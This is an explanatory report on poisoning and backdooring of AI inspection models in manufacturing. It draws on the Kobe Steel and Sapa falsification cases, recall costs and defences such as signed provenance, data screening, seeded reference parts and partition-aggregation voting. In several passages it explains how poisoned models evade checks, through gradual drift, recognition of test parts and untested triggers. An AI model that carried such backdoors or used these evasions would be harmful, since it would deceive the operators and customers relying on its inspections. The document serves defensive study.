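A company that fine-tunes a model can find poisoned examples more easily than the developer that pretrained it, because the company's dataset is much smaller. If 250 of its 5,000 examples are poisoned, an engineer who reads 100 at random has a 99% chance of seeing at least one of them. With 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining set of 260 million, reading 10,000 would give about a 1% chance. But an engineer who sees a poisoned example may not recognise it. Gibberish is obvious, but a wrong torque value looks like any other number, and Clarke and colleagues' lists contained nothing a reader could notice.

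The ByteDance allegations matter most to companies that train on shared computers, where one employee may be able to change software that everyone uses. An engineer who suspects tampering should repeat the failed job on a separate machine, with fresh copies of the software and of any model it depends on, before spending months looking for bugs in the code.

A company that buys a finished model usually can't inspect the training data. It can ask the supplier about poisoning, but its own tests are unlikely to include an attacker's trigger. The harm from a backdoor depends on what the model is allowed to do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking a model's actions before they take effect, because a harmful backdoor must eventually produce a harmful action, whatever triggers it. For example, if the caliper maker lets a language model adjust its machines, a separate program can reject any setting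 outside the range engineers have approved. A wrong setting inside that range would still get through, so someone also has to measure the parts.

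## What false quality data costs a firm: Kobe Steel and Sapa Profiles

There is no confirmed public case of a company poisoning a competitor's data to spoil its products. The ByteDance intern was an employee, and fast16 and Stuxnet almost certainly came from governments. Such attacks could still have happened unnoticed, because a successful one would look like ordinary bad quality and the victim would have no reason to call the police. Without a confirmed case, nobody has measured how such an attack affects a company's sales.

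The closest evidence comes from frauds in which a company's own staff falsified quality data. Two well-documented cases are those of Kobe Steel, a Japanese metals company, and Sapa Profiles, an aluminium manufacturer in Oregon. The staff could hold back anything they thought dangerous, whereas an outside attacker might choose to let the most dangerous products through. But the customers relied on false certificates, which put them in much the same position as the victims of an attack.

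### Kobe Steel: altered and invented measurements

Kobe Steel supplies metal to makers of cars, aircraft and trains. In October 2017 it admitted shipping products that missed customers' specifications, with false data showing that they met them. Kobe Steel (2018), drawing on an investigation by a committee of outside lawyers, reports that some staff changed measurements that fell short and others made up results for products nobody had measured. Kobe Steel's *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee’s Investigation* (2018) lists aluminium for cars and drinks cans, forged parts for aircraft and copper tubes for air conditioners among the products affected.

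Fortune (2017) put Kobe Steel's mislabelled products at about 4% of a year's aluminium and copper shipments. The company first reported about 200 affected customers, and by 26 October the number had risen to 525. The investigation later added 163, but the total of 688 counts some customers twice. Bloomberg's *Kobe Steel Chief Quits as Report Finds New Misconduct Cases* puts the number of separate customers at 605.

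The falsification started in the 1970s or earlier, according to investigators' interviews reported in Obayashi's *Kobe Steel admits data fraud went on nearly 5 decades*. The court case covered much less. The court found that three plants had sent about 300 false certificates in the year to September 2017 (The Japan Times, 2019). Prosecutors said the practice had lasted more than 40 years, but the evidence for its early years is mainly witnesses' memories.

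Several executives knew about the false data. Two had seen it while working at the plants and did not report it. A third found out in April 2017 and decided to end the bad shipments gradually. The company blamed pressure for profit, which led plants to accept orders their equipment could not reliably fulfil. Staff also wrongly believed they could ship a product that missed the specification as long as it was safe.

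Kobe Steel found the fraud itself. Its *Business Report* explains that a violation at a subsidiary in 2016 led head office to begin a quality audit in April 2017, which compared shipped products with customers' specifications as well as public standards. The aluminium and copper division discovered the falsification in late August, stopped the affected shipments and began telling customers in September, before the public announcement on 8 October. An audit of this kind might have found the fraud decades sooner. Managers had come across similar conduct before but had not done enough about it.

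### What Kobe Steel lost

Investors reacted at once. The table shows the share price before the announcement, during the following week and at the end of the financial year.

| Date | Share price (yen) | Change since 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2017 | 1,368 | – |
| 10 October 2017 | 1,068 | −22% |
| 13 October 2017 | 805 | −41% |
| 31 March 2018 | about 1,070 | −22% |

The first three prices come from Fortune and two 2017 Oman Observer articles, *Kobe Steel shares melt as false data scandal heats up* and *Japan's Kobe Steel shares dive as quality scandal spreads*. The last follows from Kobe Steel's annual results (2018), which put the company's market value at 16.5% of its total assets. The same calculation gives about 1,020 yen for March 2017, so an investor who held the shares for the whole financial year made a small gain. A rise in steel prices helped the recovery.

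In the first week, Kobe Steel's market value fell by about 204 billion yen. The following February, the company estimated that lost sales, compensation and legal costs would come to about 10 billion yen ($94 million), one-twentieth of the fall in market value. Investors may still have been right to sell, because a share price also reflects possible losses, and in October nobody could rule out recalls or a large American penalty.

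Kobe Steel made a net profit of 63.2 billion yen that year, after a loss of 23.0 billion the year before. It also sold more rolled aluminium. But the misconduct clearly reduced orders at Kobelco Research Institute, a subsidiary that tests materials. Customers depend more on a company's honesty when they buy test results than when they buy aluminium, which they can check themselves.

The scandal was public for less than half of the financial year, so these results understate the damage if customers needed time to leave. In the next year, sales rose by almost 5% but operating profit fell from 88.9 billion to 48.2 billion yen. Kobe Steel (2019) attributes the fall to equipment trouble and energy costs. Gulf Times reported in November 2017 that the company had already lost some customers, but nobody knows how much it would have sold without the scandal.

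The chief executive and the head of the aluminium and copper division resigned, and other executives took pay cuts of up to 80%. The court fined the company 100 million yen, about 0.16% of that year's profit. The US Department of Justice, which had demanded documents in October 2017, said in July 2019 that it needed no more, and Kobe Steel's *Conclusion of the Request for Document Production* (2019) concludes that the investigation was no longer active. The company also agreed on the outline of a settlement with car buyers in Canada in 2019 and with plaintiffs in the United States in 2020. Kobe Steel (2020) states that it never admitted liability in the American case.

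Kobe Steel took longer to regain its standing than to recover financially. Japanese certification bodies cancelled or suspended quality certificates at several of its aluminium and copper sites. Kobe Steel's *Status of JIS certification* (2020) shows that one aluminium plant waited 19 months to get its certificate back, and three other sites waited about 27 months. Most of the group's steel and welding plants kept their certificates.

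Checking the products also took almost 18 months. Kobe Steel's *Update on Safety Verification* (2019) reports that none of the 688 customers on its list had a safety problem, or at least an immediate one. This probably explains much of the mild outcome, since customers could go on using the products even though they had missed their specifications.

### Sapa Profiles and two lost satellites

Sapa Profiles made extrusions, long pieces of metal shaped by a press that forces the metal through an opening. Its laboratory checked them with tensile tests, which stretch a sample until it breaks and measure the force. The company admitted that its staff had falsified these tests for 19 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*.

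From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager led a scheme in which staff changed failing numbers by hand, and the false figures went onto certificates. From about 2002 to September 2015, the testing laboratory's supervisor led a similar scheme in the company's computer systems, so the switch from paper did not stop the fraud. The supervisor also told staff to run the machine too fast or cut samples incorrectly. These tricks are harder to find in the records because the machine did produce the number on the certificate. An auditor would have to watch the test or repeat it on another sample.

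The staff wanted to hide uneven quality and avoid the cost of scrapping metal. Their bonuses also depended partly on how much the plant produced.

Some of the extrusions went into NASA's rockets. A satellite travels inside a fairing, a shell that protects it in the atmosphere and is then released when explosives split a *frangible joint*. On 24 February 2009, the fairing on a Taurus XL rocket failed to separate, and the extra weight kept the Orbiting Carbon Observatory from reaching orbit. In NASA's first inquiry, investigators did not find out why the fairing had stayed on. In 2011 another Taurus XL failed in the same way and destroyed the Glory satellite.

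After years of further investigation, NASA attributed both failures to faulty aluminium from Sapa and put the loss at more than $700 million. Jim Norman, NASA's director for launch services, said the agency cannot retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them. If NASA is right about the cause, the false certificates allowed the faulty metal to be used and then gave investigators less reason to suspect it before the second launch.

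Sapa disputes NASA's account, and no court has ruled on it. The company admitted that tests were falsified and that its extrusions went into the joints, but not that the extrusions caused the failures.

In the April 2019 settlement, Sapa agreed to pay $34.1 million in restitution and forfeit $1.8 million in the criminal case, and to pay $34.6 million in the civil case. Because $23.6 million of the restitution also counted towards the civil settlement, Sapa had $11 million left to pay in the civil case. The total was therefore about $46.9 million, which the Department of Justice gives as $46 million. That is about 7% of the loss NASA reported, and part of the settlement money went to other customers.

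The next month, the company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and received three years' probation (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019). The laboratory supervisor had already received three years in prison. The US government had excluded Sapa from its contracts since September 2015.

At both companies, the false data did little visible harm to sales before it was discovered. The companies kept their customers and avoided the cost of rejecting bad metal, while their buyers bore the risk. An outside attacker who hopes to damage a company's market position faces the same delay, because sales will suffer only when products start to fail or somebody discovers the false data.

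### Why a few bad parts can cause a large recall

Suppose a production line makes 10,000 brake calipers a day, and falsified inspection lets 14 extra bad ones through each day. This is the same rate as the poisoned model's in the earlier example of a million calipers. After 90 days, customers have 1,260 extra bad calipers. If the company can't tell which ones they are, it has to recall all 900,000. At $50 each, that costs $45 million, or almost $36,000 for each extra bad one.

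The cost of such a recall is:

cost = parts made per day × days undetected × share of parts under suspicion × cost per part

The number of bad parts is not in the formula. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Situation | Extra bad parts | Suspect parts | Cost of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,260 | 900,000 | $45 million |
| Twice as many bad parts a day | 2,520 | 900,000 | $45 million |
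| Discovery after 9 days | 126 | 90,000 | $4.5 million |
| Records trace the fault to one of ten machines | 1,260 | 90,000 | $4.5 million |

*Traceability* means being able to tell which machine, mould and shift made each part. It is worth as much here as finding the attack ten times sooner. But if the attacker could also have changed the production records, the company can't use them to clear any of the parts. An attack that stayed hidden as long as fast16 might also predate the company's records.

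A larger attack can lead to a smaller recall because the company notices it sooner. Suppose 2% of the bad calipers fail soon after delivery, and the company investigates once it has 25 such failures. With 14 bad calipers a day, the investigation starts after about 89 days and the recall costs about $45 million. With 28 a day, it starts after about 45 days and the recall costs about $22 million. An attacker who wants an expensive recall has a reason to keep the number of bad parts low.

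Warranty claims alone may not reveal the problem. If the company normally gets 90 returns in 90 days, that number could easily vary by 19 by chance. The 25 additional failures would barely stand out, and only if somebody was watching the total.

The example leaves out injuries, lawsuits and the cost of finding the fault. It also assumes that the customer wants every suspect part replaced. Kobe Steel's customers could often check whether the metal was safe for its intended use. Checking costs much less than removing the metal from a finished car. BusinessLIVE's *Japan car makers vouch for safety of Kobe Steel’s aluminium parts* (2017) quotes an industry executive who expected customers to seek compensation for checks and replacements but had heard of no recalls. The article also reports that European aviation authorities advised aircraft makers to avoid Kobe Steel's products where possible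 until the checks were complete.

### How a quality scandal reduces later sales

A company can lose business long after it has replaced the bad parts. While a supplier's products are under suspicion or its certificate is suspended, customers look for alternatives. Before a car maker can buy calipers from a new supplier, it has to *qualify* that supplier by testing sample parts and checking the factory. The delay protects the old supplier for some months. But once the car maker has paid for the tests, it has an approved alternative and less reason to come back. On the first trading day after Kobe Steel's announcement, shares in its rival UACJ rose by 3%, so some investors apparently expected customers to move.

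Most of the measurements come from consumer goods. Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe (2007), in *The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness*, studied peanut butter in Australia. In 1996, Kraft recalled its two main brands after more than 100 cases of salmonella poisoning. The researchers had weekly sales and advertising figures from more than a year before the crisis to more than three years after it. In simplified form, their model for one brand is:

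change in ln(sales) = *b* + *s* × change in advertising − *r* × (last week's ln(sales) − *l* × last week's advertising)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so an increase of 0.01 means about 1% more sales. The number *b* sets the brand's basic level of sales, *s* is the immediate effect of advertising and *l* is its lasting effect. The number *r* determines how fast sales return to the level that the advertising can support. The full model also includes prices and the marketing of competing brands. Van Heerde and colleagues allowed the effects to change gradually after the crisis.

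The study found four kinds of damage: Kraft's baseline sales fell, its marketing did less to raise its own sales, competitors' marketing took more sales from it, and its marketing took fewer sales from competitors. Kraft's advertising had clearly raised sales before the crisis but had no statistically significant effect afterward. Customers' sensitivity to the brand's price did not change.

A drop in advertising's effect on sales matters when a firm plans its recovery. Suppose an extra $100,000 of advertising a week used to raise sales by 4% but now raises them by 1%. A manager who relies on the old figure to win back 8% will spend an extra $200,000 a week and gain only 2%.

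Competitors can gain a lot in the meantime. Before the crisis, the two recalled brands had 13% and 42% of the market, and both fell to zero. Their main competitor, Sanitarium, advertised that it roasted its own peanuts, and its share rose from 15% to 70%. But total demand for peanut butter fell by 30%. If these figures refer to the same period, then for every 100 jars sold before the crisis, Sanitarium's sales rose from 15 jars to 49, and the remaining brands' sales fell from 30 to 21, although they had recalled nothing.

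Other examples in the same paper vary widely. Sales of Snow Brand milk in Japan fell 88% after a food-poisoning scandal in 2000. When buyers worried about sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000, demand for two other Audi models fell too. These are well-known crises, so a typical company would probably suffer less.

Newer research covers more kinds of products but has not established a typical loss. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) reviewed marketing studies of recalls and identified possible general findings that a later meta-analysis could test. Lab Manager describes a study of meat recalls in which demand fell more than eight times as much after recalls started by a government agency as after those started by the manufacturer. This suggests that a company should announce a problem itself, but agencies may also step in more often when the danger is greater, which could explain part of the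 difference.

Research on timing usually covers the period after a problem is discovered. For example, *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) examines the time from when a manufacturer reports a defect to a US agency until owners hear that a remedy is ready. This excludes the time before the defect was detected.

None of these studies concerns falsified data, and the peanut butter results don't apply directly to industrial parts. A brake maker may have ten customers instead of millions, and it wins them through tests and prices rather than advertising. Losing one could cost it a tenth of its sales at once. But a car maker's engineers can examine the evidence that a fault has been fixed, which few peanut butter shoppers can do.

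### A visible attack: Jaguar Land Rover

An attack that everyone notices can cost far more. Hackers broke into the British car maker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025, and the company stopped production for five weeks from 1 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* (2025) reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British organisation, put the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion). More than 5,000 organisations suffered losses. MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) adds that the centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026.

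The £1.9 billion estimate covers suppliers and dealers as well as Jaguar Land Rover, although TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* (2025) gives it as the company's own cost. According to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*, analysts expected more than half of it to fall on Jaguar Land Rover. The UK government also guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan that helped the company pay its bills (teiss, 2025). The loan is not a further loss.

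Even half of £1.9 billion is more than ten times the 10 billion yen that Kobe Steel expected its scandal to cost. The ratio is rough because the companies differ in size and the estimates cover different things. But a factory that ships products with false data keeps earning revenue that a stopped factory loses every day.

Managers know about a stoppage immediately and start repairs, which limits the harm. A stoppage also gives buyers no reason to doubt cars that left the factory earlier. With falsified inspection data, the number of suspect products grows every day until somebody finds out, and customers may then wonder what else is false.

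### Who could make money from it

An investor could profit from an attack on a firm's quality data faster than a competitor, the obvious suspect. In a *short sale*, a trader borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. Someone who sold Kobe Steel's shares at 1,368 yen on 6 October 2017 and bought them back a week later at 805 yen would have made 563 yen a share before costs.

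In 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters sold shares in St. Jude Medical short because of security flaws in the company's devices, without any sabotage. The security company MedSec had found the flaws in pacemakers, defibrillators and related equipment and told Muddy Waters about them. MedSec's pay depended partly on the profit from the trade. Muddy Waters published the claims on 25 August, and the shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. In January 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that the company's home transmitter had weaknesses that could let an intruder interfere with an implanted device, but it knew of no patient who had been harmed.

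MedSec and Muddy Waters found existing flaws and announced them, which is very different from planting false data. Critics objected that the two firms told investors before the manufacturer could fix the equipment. But the case shows that someone can profit from bad news about a product's security without ever having sold a competing product.

The same trade is poorly suited to covert sabotage, because a short seller pays to borrow shares and wants the news to come out soon, while a covert attack works by staying hidden. The attacker could reveal the problem, but would then have to explain how they knew. Regulators can also look for people who sold large numbers of shares just before the announcement. Searching for genuine flaws is usually better business, since the trader avoids the crime of causing one.

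### Why covert sabotage is a poor commercial weapon

A competitor who falsified a company's quality data couldn't predict the result. Kobe Steel's data were false for decades, yet the company returned to profit in the year of the scandal. Customers may check the bad parts, find them harmless and keep buying, but if the parts are dangerous, people may die and the saboteur could face charges far more serious than computer hacking.

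The saboteur also has to keep the crime secret for years after it succeeds. A company facing a $45 million recall will pay experts to find the cause, and anyone who helped the saboteur can become a witness. If the attack is traced to the saboteur, the damages alone could exceed any sales the saboteur had won.

A quality scandal can also hurt the rest of the industry. If the peanut butter market is a guide, a small competitor that spoiled the leader's product could lose sales itself. Scandals also draw attention to similar companies. In the months after Kobe Steel's announcement, Mitsubishi Materials, Toray Industries and Ube Industries admitted falsifying their own product data. A saboteur with anything to hide would risk the same scrutiny.

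An unscrupulous competitor has simpler options, such as spreading malicious rumours, which Van Heerde and colleagues note can start a product crisis. They also report that sales at Wendy's restaurants around San Francisco fell 30% after a customer claimed to have found a finger in a bowl of chili, a claim that turned out to be a hoax.

These objections are weaker when a single decision is at stake. Suppose two companies each send 30 sample calipers to a car maker that will choose one supplier for the next five years. If one company falsifies its rival's process data so that the rival's samples come out slightly wrong, the car maker may choose the better set. There would be no recall or public scandal, and the attack would need to stay hidden for only a few weeks. A bidder could protect itself by keeping some of its samples and having an independent laboratory measure them before the decision.

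## Controls on data and models: the 2025 government guidance and what it would catch

Keeping samples can protect a single bid, but a company that retrains its inspection model every month has far more data to protect. In 2025 several governments published voluntary guidance on protecting it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers the data that companies use to train and run AI systems. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends this guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of its methods would suit a brake factory too. In December, nine agencies issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025),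 which covers the use of AI with computers that control physical equipment.

### Signed records of where data came from

The NSA's guidance starts with provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and who has changed it. Suppose a camera photographs a caliper. Software calculates the picture's digital fingerprint, and the camera's computer signs it with a secret key. When an inspector labels the picture "good", the label becomes a new entry, signed with the inspector's key. If a colleague later changes the label to "cracked", both labels stay in the record, each with a name attached. Each entry can also contain the fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate all the later ones and sign them with other people's keys.

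Software checks the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, NSA advises the company to abort the training and audit the whole database.

These records expose changes made after signing. Someone who shrank thousands of defect boxes in a steel mill's label files would leave the original boxes in the record. A supervisor at Sapa Profiles who replaced a failing test result in the computer would also have left the failing result in the record. But a signature proves who entered a figure and doesn't show whether it is true. The Sapa staff who cut samples incorrectly would have signed a number that the machine really produced, and the Kobe Steel staff who made up measurements could have signed those. Signatures also don't protect against malware, such as fast16, that falsifies a result before the engineer signs it.

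Fingerprints also protect data that a company downloads. Some large public collections are only lists of web addresses for pictures on other people's websites. When a site's owner lets the address expire, an attacker can buy it and put up different pictures. NSA estimates that an attacker can often buy control of enough pictures for about $1,000, and in one collection for as little as $60. If the list includes each picture's fingerprint, the company can discard any picture that no longer matches. The check doesn't catch a picture that was already poisoned when the list's makers took its fingerprint.

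### One person labels, another approves

Access controls keep outsiders away from the labels, but they don't stop a dishonest labeller who is authorised to access them. A company can reduce this risk by giving the right to label and the right to approve labels to different people. The approver relabels a random sample of each batch without seeing the first labels, and only approved batches go into the training set. The database administrator should have neither right and should not be able to grant either one without another person's agreement.

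How much this catches depends on how many labels are false. If 2% of them are, the approver has to relabel 149 pictures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an attacker has falsely labelled only 50 of 50,000 pictures, the approver has to relabel almost 3,000 for the same chance. Relabelling can't find clean-label poison, because its labels are correct.

The separation also fails if both people obey a manager who wants the false data, as Sapa's plant manager did. The approver should therefore report to someone outside the plant whose bonus doesn't depend on the plant's shipments.

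### Screening the training data

The NSA also recommends using software to find and remove suspicious examples before each training run. The software may look for outliers, which differ from the rest of the data, or for hidden patterns, such as a small patch that could act as a trigger.

In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues tested several screening methods on pictures containing a small coloured patch. Their own method uses an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs to rebuild each picture. It then averages the error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels and flags the picture if the highest average is unusually large. On three collections of pictures, it achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94 to 0.97, so it nearly always gave a picture with a patch a higher score than a clean one.

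PaDiM, a method factories use to find product defects, scored only 0.54 to 0.64, where guessing would score 0.50. It learns what normally appears at each position in a picture. That works well when every picture shows the same part from the same angle, but the test pictures showed varied scenes. It might do better on a factory's own pictures, which Liezenga and colleagues did not test.

Even a screen with a good AUC can leave engineers with a lot of pictures to check. Half of the test pictures contained a patch, but an attacker may poison very few. Suppose a screen flags 90% of the poisoned pictures and 10% of the clean ones. In a collection of 10,000 pictures with 50 poisoned, it would flag 45 poisoned pictures and 995 clean ones. An engineer would have to look through 1,040 pictures to find the 45, and the other five poisoned pictures would get through.

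The attack performed poorly in the same study. With 20% of the training pictures poisoned, the patch made an object detector give the wrong class in at most 10% of cases. With 40% poisoned, it worked in up to 52% of cases, but the F1 score on clean pictures fell from about 94% to between 62% and 77%. An ordinary test would have revealed that drop, even without any screening.

A screen that checks only pixels misses false labels, which caused most of the damage in the steel study. Software that automatically deletes unusual pictures may also delete examples of rare defects, such as cracks, that the model most needs to learn. A person should look at the flagged pictures before anyone removes them. Liezenga and colleagues prefer to keep poisoned data because the pictures can reveal what an attacker is trying to do.

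Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proved that a successful poisoning attack must leave a detectable statistical trace, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. They guarantee only that their test does better than guessing. In experiments, it did about as well as the best existing method. On traffic-sign images it missed 1.2% more of the poison but raised 0.4% fewer false alarms, and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly better on both measures.

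The proof assumes that the data source was clean at some point. That is reasonable for a published collection that someone alters later. But Kobe Steel's false data went back to the 1970s or earlier, so a new model there might have had no clean data for comparison. Esfandiari and colleagues also exclude attacks on the penalty that training minimizes. The contractor in BadSAD changed that penalty, so screening the pictures would not have been enough.

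Screening can also miss poison that looks harmless on its own, like the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' work. They also found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, which casts doubt on another piece of the NSA's advice, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. That advice is safer when the clean examples contradict the poison, for example when cracks similar to the mislabeled ones are labeled correctly.

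### Checks before each retraining

NSA tells companies to retest a model whenever they add new data or user feedback, and to keep test data separate from training data. For the caliper maker, this means checking the signatures on the new pictures, screening the pictures, training on the complete mixture and testing the resulting model before it reaches the production line. CISA adds that the first tests should run on equipment outside production.

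The company also has to decide which earlier model to compare the new one with. If it compares each model with the previous version and rejects any whose miss rate is more than one percentage point higher, an attacker who adds 0.9 points a month passes every check, and the miss rate rises from 2% to 12.8% in a year. If it compares each model with the original instead, it rejects the second poisoned version, which is 1.8 points worse.

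The NSA's advice on telling attacks from natural change is weak against gradual attacks. The guidance says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may be true on average, but Rubinstein and colleagues and Kravchik and colleagues built successful attacks from small steps because retraining incorporates them. A company that relies on the speed of the change would probably mistake such an attack for equipment wear. The original model may be out of date after a few years, so a fixed comparison needs test parts whose condition doesn't change.

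### Testing with seeded reference parts

Seeded reference parts provide such a comparison. The caliper maker sends 20 calipers known to be defective through inspection with the day's production and raises an alarm if the system passes two or more of them.

If the misses are independent, the probability of an alarm is:

P(alarm) = 1 − (1 − *m*)²⁰ − 20 × *m* × (1 − *m*)¹⁹

Here *m* is the miss rate, the second term is the probability of no misses, and the third is the probability of exactly one. At a normal miss rate of 2%, these probabilities are 0.668 and 0.272, so the alarm sounds falsely about 6% of the time. At a miss rate of 30%, they are 0.001 and 0.007, so the alarm sounds about 99% of the time.

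The table shows how the choice of threshold affects the test.

| True miss rate | Alarm at 1 miss | Alarm at 2 misses | Alarm at 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 33% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% | 8% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% | 32% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

With a threshold of two, a plant that runs the test on 250 working days a year would get about 15 false alarms. Testing another 20 parts after each alarm, and acting only if the second test also fails, would cut that to about one a year. A system with a 30% miss rate would still fail both tests 98% of the time.

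In the earlier example of a $45 million recall, a daily test that found the problem after one day would have left only 10,000 calipers suspect, and replacing them would have cost $500,000.

The test covers the whole chain if the company reads the result at the point where it decides what to ship. A poisoned model, an altered camera picture and a false tolerance in the database would all let the defective reference parts pass. But the test won't catch a manager who later edits the records of one bad batch, because the reference parts are not in that batch.

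Targeted attacks are harder to catch. Suppose an attack makes the model pass every hairline crack beside a bolt hole, and one of the 20 parts has such a crack. The model always misses that part, but the alarm sounds only if there is a second miss, and the chance of one among the other 19 is only 32%. With two such parts, the alarm always sounds. The company therefore needs at least two examples of every type of defect that matters, even if that means using more than 20 parts.

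A backdoor passes the test if no reference part carries the trigger, and nobody can try every possible trigger.

The attacker must also be unable to recognise the reference parts. If they always arrive at eight in the morning or have special serial numbers, tampered software can inspect them properly and pass other bad parts, much as fast16 left small practice problems alone. The company should send them at random times, just as it should choose parts for measurement at random, and replace them regularly. It must keep their pictures out of the training set, or the model may learn to recognise those particular parts. Someone must also remove each reference part from the line before it ships.

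### Many models that vote

Testing can reveal that a model has changed. To limit the effect of a small amount of poison, a company can have several models vote. NSA suggests combining distinct models, since poison may affect only some of them, but they may all make the same mistake if they learn from the same poisoned pictures. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoided this by giving each model different training examples, which provided a mathematical guarantee.

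The method assigns each training example to one model by a fixed calculation on that example alone, such as summing an image's pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of models. Adding or removing one example therefore doesn't change which models the others are assigned to. Each model trains only on its own share of the data, and the most common answer among the models becomes the final prediction.

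Suppose 250 models vote on a picture of a caliper, with 190 for "cracked" and 60 for "good". One inserted or removed example can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches from "cracked" to "good", which narrows the gap by two votes. The answer is safe against *r* such changes if:

votes for the winner − *r* > votes for the runner-up + *r*

Here *r* must be less than (190 − 60) ÷ 2, or 65. After 64 changes, the vote is at worst 126 to 124 and the answer stands. After 65, the vote could be tied, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the outcome. Altering a picture counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the guarantee covers only 32 altered pictures. If the calculation ignores labels, the guarantee covers 64 false labels, because a relabeled picture stays with the same model.

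This limit holds however the attacker designs the poisoned pictures, and it applies to backdoors too. An attacker who inserted 50 poisoned pictures into a collection of 50,000 could not have changed the answer in a vote of 190 to 60, even if the caliper carried the trigger. But the guarantee applies to each answer separately. If the models split 130 to 120 on a caliper, that answer is safe against only four changes. The answer may also be wrong without any attack, and voting doesn't protect against someone who retouches the picture during inspection.

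Accuracy falls because each model is trained on so little data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, Levine and Feizi's vote was right for about 70% of test pictures with 50 models and about 56% with 250, while a single good model trained on all the data gets more than 90% right. With 50 models, at least half of the test pictures would keep their correct answer after nine pictures were inserted into the training data. With 250 models, that number fell to five because the weaker models' votes were split more often. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn, and at least half of those test pictures would keep their correct answer after more than 500 insertions.

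If the steel mill split its 6,000 training pictures among 250 models, each model would get 24 pictures, or four of each type of defect, which is far too few to learn from. The 600 false labels in the earlier example would also be many times more than the guarantee covers. The method makes most sense for a company that has a great many pictures of simple parts and worries about a small, precise attack.

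Later work has improved the guarantee but has not removed this problem. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi cut the data into smaller pieces and gave each piece to several models. This raised the share of pictures with a guaranteed correct answer by up to 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the dataset, without reducing accuracy. In *Run-Off Election* (2023), Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues added a second round of voting between the two leading answers and achieved similar gains. Robust averaging in federated learning also limits what one participant can do, but it combines the models' parameters instead of their answers.

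### When the company stops trusting the model

All of these checks need a plan for what happens after an alarm. CISA tells operators to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI, and to make sure that ordinary automation or manual work can take over. The caliper maker might switch to human inspectors after two failed tests in a row and hold every caliper made since the last passed test.

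The plant makes a million calipers a year, or about 2,700 a day. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, a day's output takes about 23 hours of work, or three inspectors on eight-hour shifts. But CISA warns that staff who rely on AI lose the skills to work without it, so the inspectors need regular practice. Without enough trained inspectors, the plant has to stop the line or ship parts that nobody has properly checked, and a manager under pressure may decide that the alarm was false.

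CISA also recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. This exposes false data as long as the other sensor's readings don't pass through the same controller. Independent recordings help to monitor 3D printers for the same reason. Human review is much weaker if the reviewer, like the operators at Natanz, sees only data the attacker has falsified.

The December principles also advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment, because the models can invent plausible false information. This can happen without an attacker, but keeping language models out of those decisions also limits what a poisoned one could do.

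### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the only law discussed here that names data poisoning. Article 15, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and manipulated inputs "where appropriate". Providers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. A buyer could compare that figure with its own test results, though overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate.

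These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in the supply of water, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

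Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Until they finish, companies have little official guidance on which measures against poisoning are "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also found legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

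Most factory inspection will probably remain outside Article 15. The Act covers AI that is a safety component of a product, and the European Union now says this excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, so a model that checks the paint on a caliper is outside. A model that looks for cracks affects safety, but it is probably outside too, because it is a tool in the factory and not a component of the caliper. Article 15 also requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties". A labeller with a valid password may not count as one, although the sentence on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker is.

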